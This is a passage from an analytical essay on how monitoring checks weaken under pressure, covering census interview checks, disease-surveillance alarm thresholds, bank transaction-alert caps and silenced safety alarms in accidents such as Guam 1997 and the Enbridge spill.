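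Court orders may also have played a part. The National Academies report that courts prevented the Bureau from reducing its field staff, even by letting poor performers go. Some managers may have thought the orders protected interviewers who had failed. Bureau officials blamed slow dismissals on poorly trained managers who were reluctant to complete the paperwork. On average, 27 days passed between an interviewer's failure and dismissal.

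More than half of the failed interviewers left with "lack of work" as the official reason, which meant the Bureau could hire them again. One of them, after 29 failed repeat interviews, moved to the Post-Enumeration Survey, which the Bureau uses to measure how accurate the census was. The Bureau dismissed that interviewer 334 days after the official failure.

The Bureau also paid output bonuses to 1,300 of the 1,400, or 93%. It had introduced the bonuses to speed up fieldwork within the shortened schedule. The 93% is hard to interpret without knowing how many other interviewers received a bonus, but the amounts are more informative. The Bureau reported $98.4 million in bonuses for interviewers, about $330 for each one who completed a case, whereas those who failed received about $570 each. This difference does not prove that the bonuses led anyone to cheat, since someone who invented interviews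 for other reasons would have earned them too.

Nobody knows how many invented households remain in the census. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *The Census Bureau Should Address Challenges from the 2020 Post-Enumeration Survey* (2025) reports that the survey found no significant error in the national total, but significant overcounts or undercounts in 14 states. Invented households are one of many possible causes of those state errors, and they could cancel out missed households in the national total. The survey was also weaker than the 2010 one, with a response rate of 83% compared with 97%.

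### Similar lapses without the August deadline

The August deadline does not seem to have caused all these problems, since similar ones occurred in the trial for the census, which the deadline did not affect. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *2020 Census* (2019) found that in the address-checking phase, in autumn 2017, supervisors resolved some alerts, including alerts about possible fraud, late or not at all. The Bureau had told them to resolve alerts "immediately" but had not defined the word. In the interviewing phase that followed in Providence County, Rhode Island, staff left 9,818 of 64,051 alerts unresolved.

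By that measure, the Bureau did far better under the compressed schedule, leaving only 0.12% unresolved. The improvement may be real, or supervisors may have learned to close alerts without investigating them. Comparing the notes from the trial and the census could help show which explanation is right.

Operational pressure also affected the trial. Years before the pandemic, the Bureau did not have enough staff to develop one of the systems needed for repeat interviews in time, so it could not test them fully. The clerks' part of the process went untested, which weakened the checks. In 2020 the unfinished software let clerks pass a case while entering a reason that applied only to failures.

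Audits of the Bureau's other surveys found similar lapses. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *The Census Bureau Needs to Improve Its Performance Management Processes* (2023) covers surveys of housing, spending and employment from 2019 to 2021. In the 2019 housing survey, repeat interviews took place an average of 47 days after the originals, against a target of 14. The Bureau completed 77% of the eligible repeat interviews selected at random in that survey, compared with 82% of all those selected in the census. The 18% left unfinished in the census was therefore not unusual for the Bureau, even compared with a year without a pandemic or a compressed census schedule.

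The same audit found that, depending on the survey, managers did not refer 50% to 82% of discrepancies for investigation. Most kinds of discrepancy are minor, so many of these decisions may have been right, but managers had no policy to guide them and kept no record when they decided against an investigation. The Bureau also let most suspected falsifiers keep working on the housing survey. When suspicion arose, it removed only two of the 27 interviewers who were later confirmed to have falsified data.

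The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Data Collection and Quality Control Procedures* (2026) examined the 2022 American Community Survey, a large yearly survey. It describes a tool that the Census Bureau built after an interviewer manipulated answers, distorted the 2017 estimates for Delaware and still passed a repeat interview. The tool finds interviewers whose data look unusual compared with their colleagues' data, and head office then asks the regional office to investigate within two weeks. The Bureau did not make sure that regional offices met this deadline, and in a sample of 55 answered inquiries, 42 of the answers were late.

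The explanations for these lapses include several that have nothing to do with deadlines:

| Survey | Lapse | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Housing survey, 2019 | Repeat interviews took 47 days on average instead of 14 | Too few staff |
| Post-Enumeration Survey, early 2020 | 24 of 66 sampled checks of address lists took more than three days | Software was not ready, and managers put cases on hold |
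| Post-Enumeration Survey, mid-2020 | Staff reviewed 23% of areas in one matching operation instead of about 33% | An attempt to keep to the original schedule |
| American Community Survey, 2022 | In 13 of 86 sampled cases without an interview, supervisors accepted a result that did not match the notes | Interviewers submitted cases on the last days of the month |
| American Community Survey, 2022 | Regional offices answered 42 of 55 inquiries late | No rule required an answer within two weeks |

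Two of the five explanations involve a schedule. In the matching operation, the Bureau first asked to drop the entire step, then gave staff about four weeks to do as much as they could, and they finished half of the areas. The month-end problem is especially useful because it recurs in ordinary years. If deadlines weaken supervision, the Bureau's own records should show that supervisors accepted more mismatched cases from the end of the month than from the beginning.

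All these audits come from one office. Its job is to find faults, and it selects some surveys because they look risky. The audits show that such lapses are common at the Bureau, but they don't show how often the lapses occur.

### What the deadline explains

The August deadline best explains the cuts to repeat interviews. The Bureau made them as it adopted the shorter schedule, and its officials gave the deadline as the reason. The pandemic explains them poorly, because it made households harder to reach, which would have been a reason to try on more days. The return to six days is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge ordered the Bureau to reverse the cuts. We cannot tell whether the Bureau would have restored the checks if it had been given only more time.

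The cuts may have been reasonable. First interviews and repeat interviews drew on the same workforce, so each check the Bureau dropped freed someone to visit an uncounted household, which mattered more with less than eight weeks available. But whether the cuts were justified also depended on how much bad data they would let through, and the Bureau offered only an assurance that statistical selection would compensate. Without a measurement of how much more bad data went undetected, the cuts were erosion, even if they proved worthwhile.

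The August deadline cannot have caused the change to escalation, because the Bureau made the change six months earlier, before the pandemic interrupted fieldwork. But the stated reason was managers' workload, which is also a form of operational pressure. The staff shortages in the trial and the housing survey suggest that pressure played a part there too. The census therefore gives more support to the broad claim that pressure loosens monitoring than to the narrower claim that a sudden deadline does.

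Weak supervision is the most likely cause of the thin notes, based on the evidence. Managers were not checking what supervisors wrote, so a supervisor who typed one word risked little at any time of year. The deadline and the pandemic may have made this worse. The pandemic cut interviewers' classroom training from two days to a two-hour appointment. The Bureau could isolate the deadline's effect by comparing notes from the same offices before and after August 3. Only the areas that started in July would have notes from both periods, but there are millions of alerts on file, so those areas might provide enough notes for the comparison.

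## Thresholds set to staff capacity in disease surveillance and banking

The Census Bureau cut its checks for part of one operation, but other organisations match the number of alerts to the size of their staff for years at a time. Some health agencies do this openly, and New York City's health department has helped to publish advice on it. U.S. Bank did it for at least five years without telling its regulator, and incurred heavy penalties in 2018. The health agencies and the bank all faced more alerts than their staff could examine, so a shortage of staff does not explain why the agencies' practice is accepted and the bank's was unlawful.

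### How England assesses its alarms

Health agencies look for outbreaks partly by counting reports of symptoms, such as helpline calls about diarrhoea, because these counts arrive sooner than laboratory results. Epidemiologists call this syndromic surveillance. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) describes England's system, which checks more than 12,000 series of counts every day. For each series, the software estimates the normal count for that day and raises an alarm if the actual count passes a statistical limit. Some alarms mark a count that is unusual for the time of year, and others mark a sudden recent rise.

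An analyst then scores the alarm from 0 to 3 on each of four points: how large the excess is, whether the alarm repeats an earlier one, whether several data sources agree, and whether the rise runs against the national trend. If the total is high enough, the analyst usually brings in a consultant epidemiologist, who considers the season, the location, the patients' ages and the severity of illness. They can alert public health colleagues, keep monitoring, or take no action.

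Lake and colleagues obtained the record of all 67,505 alarms from August 2013 to October 2015, or around 100 a day:

| Decision | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 62 | 0.09% |
| Monitor | 380 | 0.56% |
| No action | 67,063 | 99.35% |

Lake and colleagues therefore write that 0.1% of alarms matter for public health. *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (Colón-González, Lake and colleagues, 2018), by a team with several of the same members, puts the share that leads to public health action at around 0.8%, without showing how that figure was calculated. The two percentages probably measure different things. The 0.8% could refer to alerts and monitoring decisions together, which come to 0.65% of alarms, or to the roughly 0.85% that epidemiologists scored at the second stage. By any of these counts, more than 99% of alarms led to no action.

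The agency accepts this because it wants to avoid missing outbreaks. The low threshold takes up analysts' time, and Lake and colleagues tested whether software could save some of it. Their best classifier for finding alerts picked out 864 of the 67,505 alarms, about 1%, as needing an alert or monitoring. These included 365 of the 442 alarms that staff had acted on. The 77 it missed included 8 of the 62 alerts. The classifier relied on information that staff had produced by assessing the alarms, including whether the analyst had called in an epidemiologist, so the agency could not have used it to skip the assessment. Lake and colleagues recommend it only as an aid.

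The alarm records do not show outbreaks that raised no alarm, although analysts added a few cases (about 0.1% of the total) after noticing something unusual themselves. Colón-González and colleagues measured misses by adding simulated outbreaks to realistic background data. The system consistently detected influenza pandemics, but was unlikely to detect outbreaks of cryptosporidiosis, a waterborne bowel infection, that made fewer than 1,000 people ill. England therefore has an estimate of what its threshold misses, which most of the organisations described so far could not provide.

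By 2024 the workload seems to have fallen. Elliot (2024) reports in *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* that staff assessed more than 50 alarms each working day, although the service had grown from four to six data systems. This does not show that anyone raised the threshold, because the service still used the statistical method it had developed for the 2012 Olympics, the data sources had changed, and "more than 50" is only a lower limit.

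### Five alarms a month in Cincinnati

Health officials in Cincinnati reduced alarms much more sharply, but they could not tell what they would miss. The city was the first to try a system that the US Environmental Protection Agency had designed to detect contaminated drinking water. One part of it scanned emergency calls every hour for local clusters of symptoms such as breathing problems and seizures. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* (Haas, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) reports that this part raised 85 alarms between January 2008 and May 2009, about five a month, and that all of them were false.

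The local health agencies that investigated the alarms decided there were too many. After reviewing about 14 months of records, the project team added a filter in May 2009 that required a cluster to contain at least 17 calls to raise an alarm. The filter would have removed 78 of the 85 earlier alarms. Over the next 13 months, the system raised only one alarm, for a cluster of 19 calls, and it was also false.

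Five alarms a month is few compared with England's 100 a day, and an investigator could close many of them after checking how dispatchers had coded the calls and whether other data showed the same pattern. The complaint may have been more about nuisance than lack of time, since the average alarm involved only nine calls and the agencies were most interested in large events. Haas and colleagues argue that staff are more likely to investigate every alarm when there are fewer. This is a reasonable expectation, but they did not measure it.

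They also acknowledge that the filter makes the system less sensitive and could cause it to miss events with few calls. It can also delay the detection of large events, because the alarm cannot sound before the seventeenth call. Large outbreaks can look small at first. Haas and colleagues cite a salmonella outbreak in Alamosa County, Colorado, that affected an estimated 12,000 people, in which officials knew of 19 cases eight days after the first report.

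No contamination occurred during the study, so the team had no true event to test the filter on. All 85 old alarms were false, so the team could use them to estimate how much work the filter would save, but not what it would miss. Simulation could have helped, as it did in England. The team could have added invented clusters of calls to real records and counted how many the system detected, and how quickly, with and without the filter. The fire department had already run an exercise with its call dispatchers, after which the team added burns and blisters to the symptoms it monitored.

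Network outages also weakened the system, delaying the call data by more than a day on seven occasions. The longest interruptions that Haas and colleagues describe lasted about nine, seven and five days, the last because a subscription had expired. During such interruptions, no threshold would have let the system warn of a fast-acting poison in time.

### National thresholds in China

In China, the national disease control agency recommends thresholds for the whole country. *How to select a proper early warning threshold to detect infectious disease* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) explains that the threshold is usually a single case for nine severe diseases, such as plague and cholera. For common diseases, the system compares the past week's cases with those in 25 earlier weeks, which are the same week and the two weeks on each side of it in each of the previous five years. It sends a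 signal to local staff if the new count exceeds the recommended 80th percentile, meaning it is higher than about 80% of the earlier counts. Staff then have 12 hours to check by phone or in person and report back.

An 80th percentile threshold guarantees many false alarms. Even if a disease is no more common than in earlier years, case counts will exceed the threshold about one week in five, or about ten weeks a year for each disease in each county. The threshold for dengue was only the 50th percentile, according to *Evaluation of the Performance of a Dengue Outbreak Detection Tool for China*. The lower threshold would be sensible if a missed dengue outbreak does more harm than a missed mumps outbreak.

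Kuang, Yang and colleagues (2012) report in *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms* that an analysis of the system had found many false signals by the end of 2010. They looked for a better detection method rather than a higher threshold. Using about 7,000 simulated outbreaks, they compared three methods, each set to raise false alarms on about 5% of days without an outbreak. The percentile method detected 70% of outbreaks, after an average of 1.7 days. The other two detected 56% and 59% and took about 2.5 days. An agency short of staff can therefore sometimes catch more outbreaks with the same amount of checking by changing its detection method.

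Wang and colleagues' study of one Shanghai district favoured lower thresholds for four of six diseases. For chickenpox, the lower threshold detected simulated outbreaks between half a day and two days sooner, but it also raised more false alarms. Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on how much staff time the extra checks would take, which the study did not measure. The evidence for rubella is weak because the chosen threshold picked up only half of the weeks it was meant to flag and wrongly flagged 39% of the rest. The researchers also judged thresholds against another statistical rule instead of confirmed outbreaks.

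### Advice from New York and the pressure of COVID-19

New York City's health department explicitly takes staffing into account. In *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan*, Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues (2024) advise other health departments on setting up the software New York uses to find disease clusters. The threshold is based on how often chance alone would produce a cluster as strong as the one detected. New York usually flags clusters that chance would produce no more than once in 100 days. A department that monitored 70 diseases this way could expect up to about 255 false signals a year.

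Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend that a department raise its threshold if it receives more weak signals than it has the resources to act on, and lower it if the threshold is a year or more and the department is missing clusters it could act on. At a threshold of one year, the same 70 diseases would produce at most about 70 false signals. Before relying on a system, the department should replay data from a known past outbreak to see how quickly the software would have detected it. Repeating this test whenever it raises the threshold would give the department at least some evidence about misses and delays.

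During COVID-19, New York raised a different setting, the minimum number of cases in a cluster. It normally looks for clusters of as few as two cases, but when case numbers were high it set the minimum for COVID-19 at 100 and also required a cluster to have lasted at least 14 days. Levin-Rector and colleagues give no dates for the change, but they explain that the department was using the clusters to direct resources to areas with high and rising transmission, rather than to interview patients and find a common source. The department changed the threshold to suit this task, since a cluster of two cases is useful only to someone who can interview both patients. The surge was probably one reason the task changed, because nobody could have investigated every small cluster.

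In February 2020, the British government's scientific advisers recorded that Public Health England could trace and isolate the contacts of only about five new COVID-19 cases a week, or perhaps 50 if it expanded. On March 12, the government ended routine testing and contact tracing in the community. Limited capacity was one reason, but the advisers had also concluded that tracing would stop being useful once the virus was spreading widely. The government started large-scale tracing in England at the end of May, after recruiting thousands of tracers.

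These examples concern surges in disease. There is much less evidence on deadlines, and none of these studies compares an agency's thresholds before and after a new deadline. The closest case is the 2012 London Olympics, which had a fixed opening date. *Novel public health risk assessment process developed to support syndromic surveillance* (Smith, Elliot and colleagues, 2016) describes how England's health agency created its two-stage assessment so that the people leading the response would not be "inundated" with alarms. According to the *Syndromic Surveillance London 2012 report*, a daily list of unexplained alarms would have been of little use to these leaders.

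The assessment meant that fewer alarms reached the leaders, but scientists still examined every one. Elliot reports that the agency also received money for more staff and kept a larger budget after the Games. In this case, a fixed date and a heavier workload led to more checking. The Olympics were unusual, though, because the government knew the date years ahead and was willing to pay.

### Alert caps at U.S. Bank

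Banks in the United States must monitor transactions for signs of crime and file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank, whose overstretched staff were discussed earlier, limited its monitoring. The bank's software applied 22 rules to its transactions. From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts a month and capped the six rules that would have produced the most.

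For much of this time, the bank had between 25 and 30 investigators. In December 2009, the officer in charge of its money-laundering controls forecast that alerts would rise by 47% and inquiries from law enforcement by 123%. The officer wrote again in April 2010, asking to discuss adding staff. According to FinCEN, the chief compliance officer instead limited the monitoring to match the staff available. In 2012 the bank still had only 30 investigators for assets of over $340 billion. It also paid them less than its competitors did, and some left to work for them.

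An employee wrote in internal notes that the number of alerts the team examined was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels" and called this a risk. FinCEN chose which documents to quote while building a case for a penalty. Even so, these documents are much better evidence of motive than a later explanation to auditors, because people inside the bank wrote them while the caps were in place.

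The caps were one of several ways in which the bank reduced its workload. Reviews that the bank carried out later give some idea of the losses:

| Practice | Finding |
|---|---|
| Suppressing alerts, including through caps | The bank filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity, mostly from six-month periods in 2013 and 2014 |
| Blocking new alerts on an account for 90 days after an alert | For three sample rules, this suppressed about 6,888 useful alerts |
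| Leaving alerts on wire transfers unread | In June 2013, the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of over 57,000 customers with alerts |
| Leaving some transfers by non-customers out of the software | The bank failed to detect over $12 million in suspicious transfers in six months |

The 90-day rule resembles the eight-hour silences after sepsis alerts, but it lasted far longer. It blocked new alerts on an account even when the first alert had led to a suspicious activity report.

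Including reports delayed by other failures, the bank eventually filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million. Its reviews covered only part of the period, so the total number of missed reports was probably higher.

### What the bank's own tests found

From 2007 to April 2012, U.S. Bank tested samples of alerts that fell just below its limits. In November 2011, the bank's staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report.

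That is a very high rate for alerts the bank had chosen to ignore. In the earlier worked example, only about 1 in 300 cases between the two thresholds was harmful. When half of the ignored alerts deserve a report, the bank saves only two reviews for each report it misses. Its limits made sense only if a missed report did less harm than the cost of two reviews.

A suspicious activity report records a suspicion, so 50% is not the share of transactions that were criminal. The bank also sampled only just below its limits, and the share would presumably have been lower further down. The tests therefore showed that the bank should have kept lowering its limits and retesting until the ignored alerts were no longer worth reading, not that it should have read every alert.

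Below-threshold testing can also reveal only activity that the monitor has scored and ranked below the threshold. Even perfect testing of its caps would have revealed nothing about transfers that U.S. Bank had never entered in the software. To find suspicious transfers among them, the bank would have needed to sample the transactions themselves.

Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped testing in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it stopped because the tests were revealing a continuing problem. In 2009, the officer in charge of money-laundering controls had warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the bank should examine more alerts because of the results.

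It is hard to rely on organisations to test themselves when the results can be used against them. The bank's below-threshold tests gave FinCEN some of its best evidence that the bank knew what it was missing. A bank that had never tested would have missed the same transactions but left less proof. Unless regulators require such testing, or treat its absence as a failure in itself, a cautious lawyer might advise a bank not to start.

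### Concealment and penalties

The bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had warned it several times against limiting its monitoring to what its staff could handle. The bank took steps to avoid disclosing the caps. When it hired new officials to run its anti-money-laundering controls in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the monitoring practices and had at least tacitly approved them. In 2013 employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps as a weakness, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to them.

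An independent check of the software might have exposed the problem sooner. In 2008 the regulator found that the bank had not validated the software, and in 2010 it found that the person who had since validated it was not independent. Even after that, the employee who managed the software continued to prepare the validations.

FinCEN fined the bank $185 million in February 2018 and let it satisfy part of the penalty through payments to the Justice Department. Several agencies acted together, and Bethencourt's *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures* puts their combined fines and forfeitures at more than $613 million. That would have paid for 1,000 investigators for six years, assuming $100,000 a year each. The caps were a poor bargain in hindsight, but the bank saved on salaries every year and was not penalized until more than three years after it dropped the caps. A manager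 who expected to leave before then had little financial reason to object to them.

In 2020, FinCEN addressed this problem by ordering Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, to pay $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Bethencourt reports that LaFontaine had failed to remove the limits on alerts and had allowed staffing to remain inadequate. A personal penalty makes the decision-maker bear some of the consequences of misses, which otherwise fall on the victims of crime. It could also make officials reluctant to approve even justified reductions in alerts, unless regulators make clear what evidence would protect them.

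### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank's American business saved money without using a cap. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, among other charges, and agreed to pay about $3 billion to US authorities. According to the Justice Department, senior executives had insisted that budgets not grow from year to year, even though the bank's business and risks were growing.

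Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD Bank did not monitor about 92% of its transaction volume, worth roughly $18.3 trillion. Its monitoring software excluded most checks and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that US banks use for payments such as salaries and bills. From 2014 to late 2022, the bank added no new monitoring rules and made no significant change to the existing ones. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

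Leaving a transaction out of monitoring has the same effect as setting an impossibly high threshold for it. Most of the unmonitored transactions were no doubt harmless, so the 92% doesn't measure how much crime the bank missed. But the case shows that monitoring can weaken without anyone loosening it. If a bank grows and its customers find new ways to pay while its rules stay the same, its monitoring covers less of the risk each year, and an auditor who looks only for changes to thresholds will miss the decline.

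### Tuning and erosion in the two fields

The four questions that help to tell tuning from erosion bring out what Cincinnati and U.S. Bank had in common, as well as how they differed:

| Question | Cincinnati's 17-call filter | U.S. Bank's caps |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone measure the added misses? | No, only the alarms saved | Yes, until April 2012 |
| Did someone with no stake in output decide? | No, the agencies that handled the alarms asked for fewer | No, managers who controlled staffing kept the caps |
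| Did the organisation record the change and its reasons? | Yes, and the team published them | Yes, but it kept them from its regulator |
| Would the change lapse when the pressure ended? | No end date | No, the caps lasted at least five years |

U.S. Bank did better than Cincinnati on the first question because it had evidence about its misses, but measuring misses helps only if the organisation acts on the result. The bank had strong evidence that its misses were unacceptable and responded by ending the tests, so its caps were plainly erosion. Cincinnati had no evidence about whether its added misses were acceptable, so its filter was not tuning either. Whether it was erosion depends on whether the agencies were short of time or simply tired of false alarms.

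Haas and colleagues published the old rule, the new rule and the number of alarms under each, so anyone can see what is missing and suggest a test. U.S. Bank's regulator could not do this for the bank's caps because it did not know about them.

In disease surveillance, the seasonal thresholds tested in England and Shandong province come out best because researchers measured what they would miss. New York's advice could lead to either tuning or erosion. A department that raises its threshold to suit its resources is tuning if it replays past outbreaks at the new setting and the losses are acceptable. Without the replay, it knows only that its list of signals is shorter. The 100-case minimum for COVID-19 does well on the fourth question because the health department tied it to periods of high case numbers.

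### A ban that New York dropped

In December 2015, New York State's Department of Financial Services published a draft of Part 504, a rule on how banks monitor transactions. The draft would have barred banks from changing their monitoring programmes to avoid filing suspicious activity reports, or because they lacked the resources to review the alerts.

The final rule, adopted in June 2016 and effective from January 2017, does not contain that ban. Instead, a bank that finds part of its programme needs material improvement must document the problem and its plans to fix it, and keep the documents available for inspection. It also requires banks to provide funding and qualified staff, and to keep reviewing whether their thresholds are suitable. The rule covers banks that New York charters or licenses, so it would not have applied to U.S. Bank, which has a national charter.

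The draft would have been easier to apply in a case like U.S. Bank's, where internal documents gave staffing as the reason for the limits. Without such documents, a regulator would have struggled to prove why a bank had changed a threshold, because nearly any increase also removes false alarms, which the bank could give as its reason. A strict ban could also do harm, because when five reviewers face an unsorted queue of 1,009 alerts, raising the threshold helps them catch more harmful cases. The draft would have prohibited that change if the bank made it for lack of staff.

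The final rule avoids that problem, but it only requires a bank to document the weaknesses it has identified, so a bank that stops looking will have fewer to document. A stronger rule would let a bank raise a threshold during a staff shortage only if it tests a sample of alerts below the new threshold, shows the results to its regulator, and restores the old threshold by a fixed date unless the results justify keeping the new one. U.S. Bank could not have met those conditions after November 2011 without lowering its thresholds.

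## Silenced alarms in plants, pipelines and transport

U.S. Bank capped its alerts because it had too few people to read them. In transport and heavy industry, the reason usually recorded for weakening an alarm is that it kept going off when nothing was wrong. Five well-known accidents between 1994 and 2018 involved an alarm that failed to protect people or the environment, but the record of only one mentions a wish to keep equipment running.

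### Alarms silenced as a nuisance

On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hill while approaching the airport on Guam. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Boeing 747-300*, a summary by the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's handling of the approach. But the minimum safe altitude warning in the controllers' radar software also failed to alert them that the aircraft was too low.

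FAA staff had intentionally inhibited the warning to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts, according to the *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The staff set the software to check only aircraft between 54 and 55 nautical miles away. That ring covers less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles, and none of the area where aircraft land.

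The people involved reportedly agreed to keep the change only until they found a better solution, but nobody documented the agreement. The new setting took effect in February 1995. In July an evaluation of the facility noted that the warning was operating but inhibited, and the setting stayed as it was. When staff installed a new version of the software in April 1996, they carried the setting over.

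After the crash, the FAA restored the warning in 17 days by adjusting other settings to reduce false alarms. Guam still had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, but staff had gone without the warning for two and a half years while waiting for a solution. Perhaps they had no engineer free to work on it, which would make this partly a case of operational pressure, but the chronology does not mention a shortage of engineers.

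The FAA already had reason to know this kind of change was dangerous. In 1989, a USAir jet descended too early near Kansas City and struck four transmission cables. The altitude warning did not sound because the jet was in an area where the FAA had inhibited the warning to reduce false alerts. According to its report on the Guam crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible. The FAA changed its guidance, and the NTSB closed the matter as acceptably resolved in January 1994, 13 months before the change at Guam took effect.

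A small plane crashed in Maryland in October 1996 after software at a Washington-area radar facility had raised four low-altitude alerts. The controllers did not recall seeing or hearing any of them. An NTSB investigator found the radar room's only speaker for these alerts covered with heavy paper, apparently held on with masking tape.

The evidence about the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, comes mainly from one witness. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010) reports what Michael Williams, a technician on the rig, told a federal investigation. Williams said that when he checked the fire alarm system about a year before the explosion, it was in "inhibited" mode, which meant the control panel would show a problem but no general alarm would sound across the rig. He said colleagues told him that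 managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m., and that he complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion.

Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed this. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*, the company cited crew members who said they had heard alarms and an April inspection that found no gas detectors inhibited except those under repair. Neither point contradicts Williams, because a detector can report to the control panel while the general alarm stays silent, and a person can sound an alarm by hand. The evidence about the motive is weaker than the evidence about the alarm, because Williams was repeating an explanation he had heard from others. The alarm could have affected how soon people knew about the blowout, but it could not have prevented it.

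Uber's developers delayed an automatic response rather than weakening an audible alarm. In March 2018, one of its self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly reclassified her and did not predict her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered an imminent collision. The developers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking so that the software could verify the hazard or the person at the wheel could take over. They feared that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

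The delay made the car more dependent on the person at the wheel, who was looking at a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. As with the space shuttle's O-rings, people who were counting on one safeguard saw the others as less important.

### Alarms explained away at Enbridge

NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes an earlier spill at Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company. One of its pipelines broke in Minnesota in March 1991 and spilled 1.7 million gallons of oil. Control room staff attributed the alarms to faulty instruments and column separation (a pocket of vapour in a partly filled line), and kept pumping for more than an hour. Enbridge then introduced a rule that operators must shut down a line if they cannot explain abnormal readings within 10 minutes.

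At 5:58 p.m. on July 25, 2010, another Enbridge pipeline, Line 6B, burst near Marshall, Michigan, during the last stages of a planned shutdown. The company's leak-detection software, which compares expected and metered flow in each section of pipe, raised a severe alarm within minutes, but the alarm cleared by itself as the oil stopped moving. An analyst told the operator that column separation had caused the alarm.

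The next shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and the first severe alarm came eight minutes later. By about 5 a.m., staff were pumping in some 396,000 gallons of oil an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The operator said that either the line had drained during the shutdown or "I'm leaking". Staff stopped the pumps at 5:03 a.m.

The analyst on duty called the alarm "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation, and a supervisor approved a second attempt. That attempt lasted from 7:20 to 7:52 and produced more alarms. Later that morning a regional manager agreed to a third attempt, reasoning that somebody would have phoned if the pipe had burst. At 11:17, before the third attempt began, a gas company worker phoned to report oil in a creek.

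The two restarts lasted 91 minutes in total and sent about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the whole spill. If staff had stopped each one after 10 minutes, they would have pumped about 150,000 gallons, assuming a steady flow, and the spill would have been more than 60% smaller.

Staff got around the rule partly by using a draft procedure that Enbridge had sent them for comment in May but had not approved. The draft let an operator estimate how long a partly empty line would take to fill, and start counting the 10 minutes only after that. A shift leader who knew it was a draft used it during the first restart and estimated 20 minutes, which extended the limit to about 30 minutes, but the line ran for 59.

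Frequent false alarms had made staff more likely to dismiss a real one. The analyst told investigators that on a typical shift, three out of five calls about leak alarms turned out to be column separation, and an operator said that staff had become used to exceeding the 10-minute limit. On Line 6B, however, records showed only three such alarms in the previous year and none before that. None of the three indicated a vapour pocket near Marshall, where the ground is fairly flat and such pockets are unlikely. Staff treated the alarm like the common ones they were used to, and nobody checked the records that would have shown it was unusual.

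The NTSB attributes these decisions to poor training and teamwork, inconsistent procedures and a culture that tolerated breaking the rule. It compares that culture to NASA's before the Challenger accident. It does not blame a delivery deadline, and Enbridge's operators had the authority to stop the flow without fear of repercussions. The clearest staff shortage in the NTSB's account was at the federal pipeline regulator, which had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time employees to oversee 450 spill response plans and had approved a deficient one from Enbridge. That shortage made the clean-up worse but did not affect how the control room handled its alarms.

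### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. Nobody had silenced the alarms, but there were too many of them.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the excessive alarms among several failings. Displays gave operators no overview of the process, and the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The plant had also been modified without anyone assessing the possible consequences.

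The HSE also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. This is the only one of the five cases where the record suggests that a wish to maintain output played a part. That wish did not lead anyone to loosen an alarm, but it probably gave the disturbance more time to grow. With an alarm sounding every few seconds, operators had little chance of finding the ones that mattered, just as if someone had switched those alarms off.

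### Nuisance, output or confusion

| Case | What happened to the alarm | Who was responsible | Main reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven, 1994 | Operators could not keep up with it | The refinery's designers and managers | Alarm flood, made worse by keeping the unit running |
| Guam, 1997 | It covered almost none of the airspace | FAA staff | Nuisance |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | It no longer sounded across the rig | Rig managers, according to one witness | Nuisance |
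| Enbridge, 2010 | Staff explained it away and ignored the time limit | Control room staff and supervisors | Confusion, encouraged by earlier false alarms |
| Uber, 2018 | Braking waited one second | Software developers | Nuisance |

The record does not show in any of these cases that a deadline or a shortage of reviewers led somebody to loosen an alarm. The cases are much better evidence that organisations weaken alarms that are usually false. More controllers at Guam would not have made the altitude warning more accurate, and Enbridge's analyst would not have learned that the ground near Marshall was flat just by having more time.

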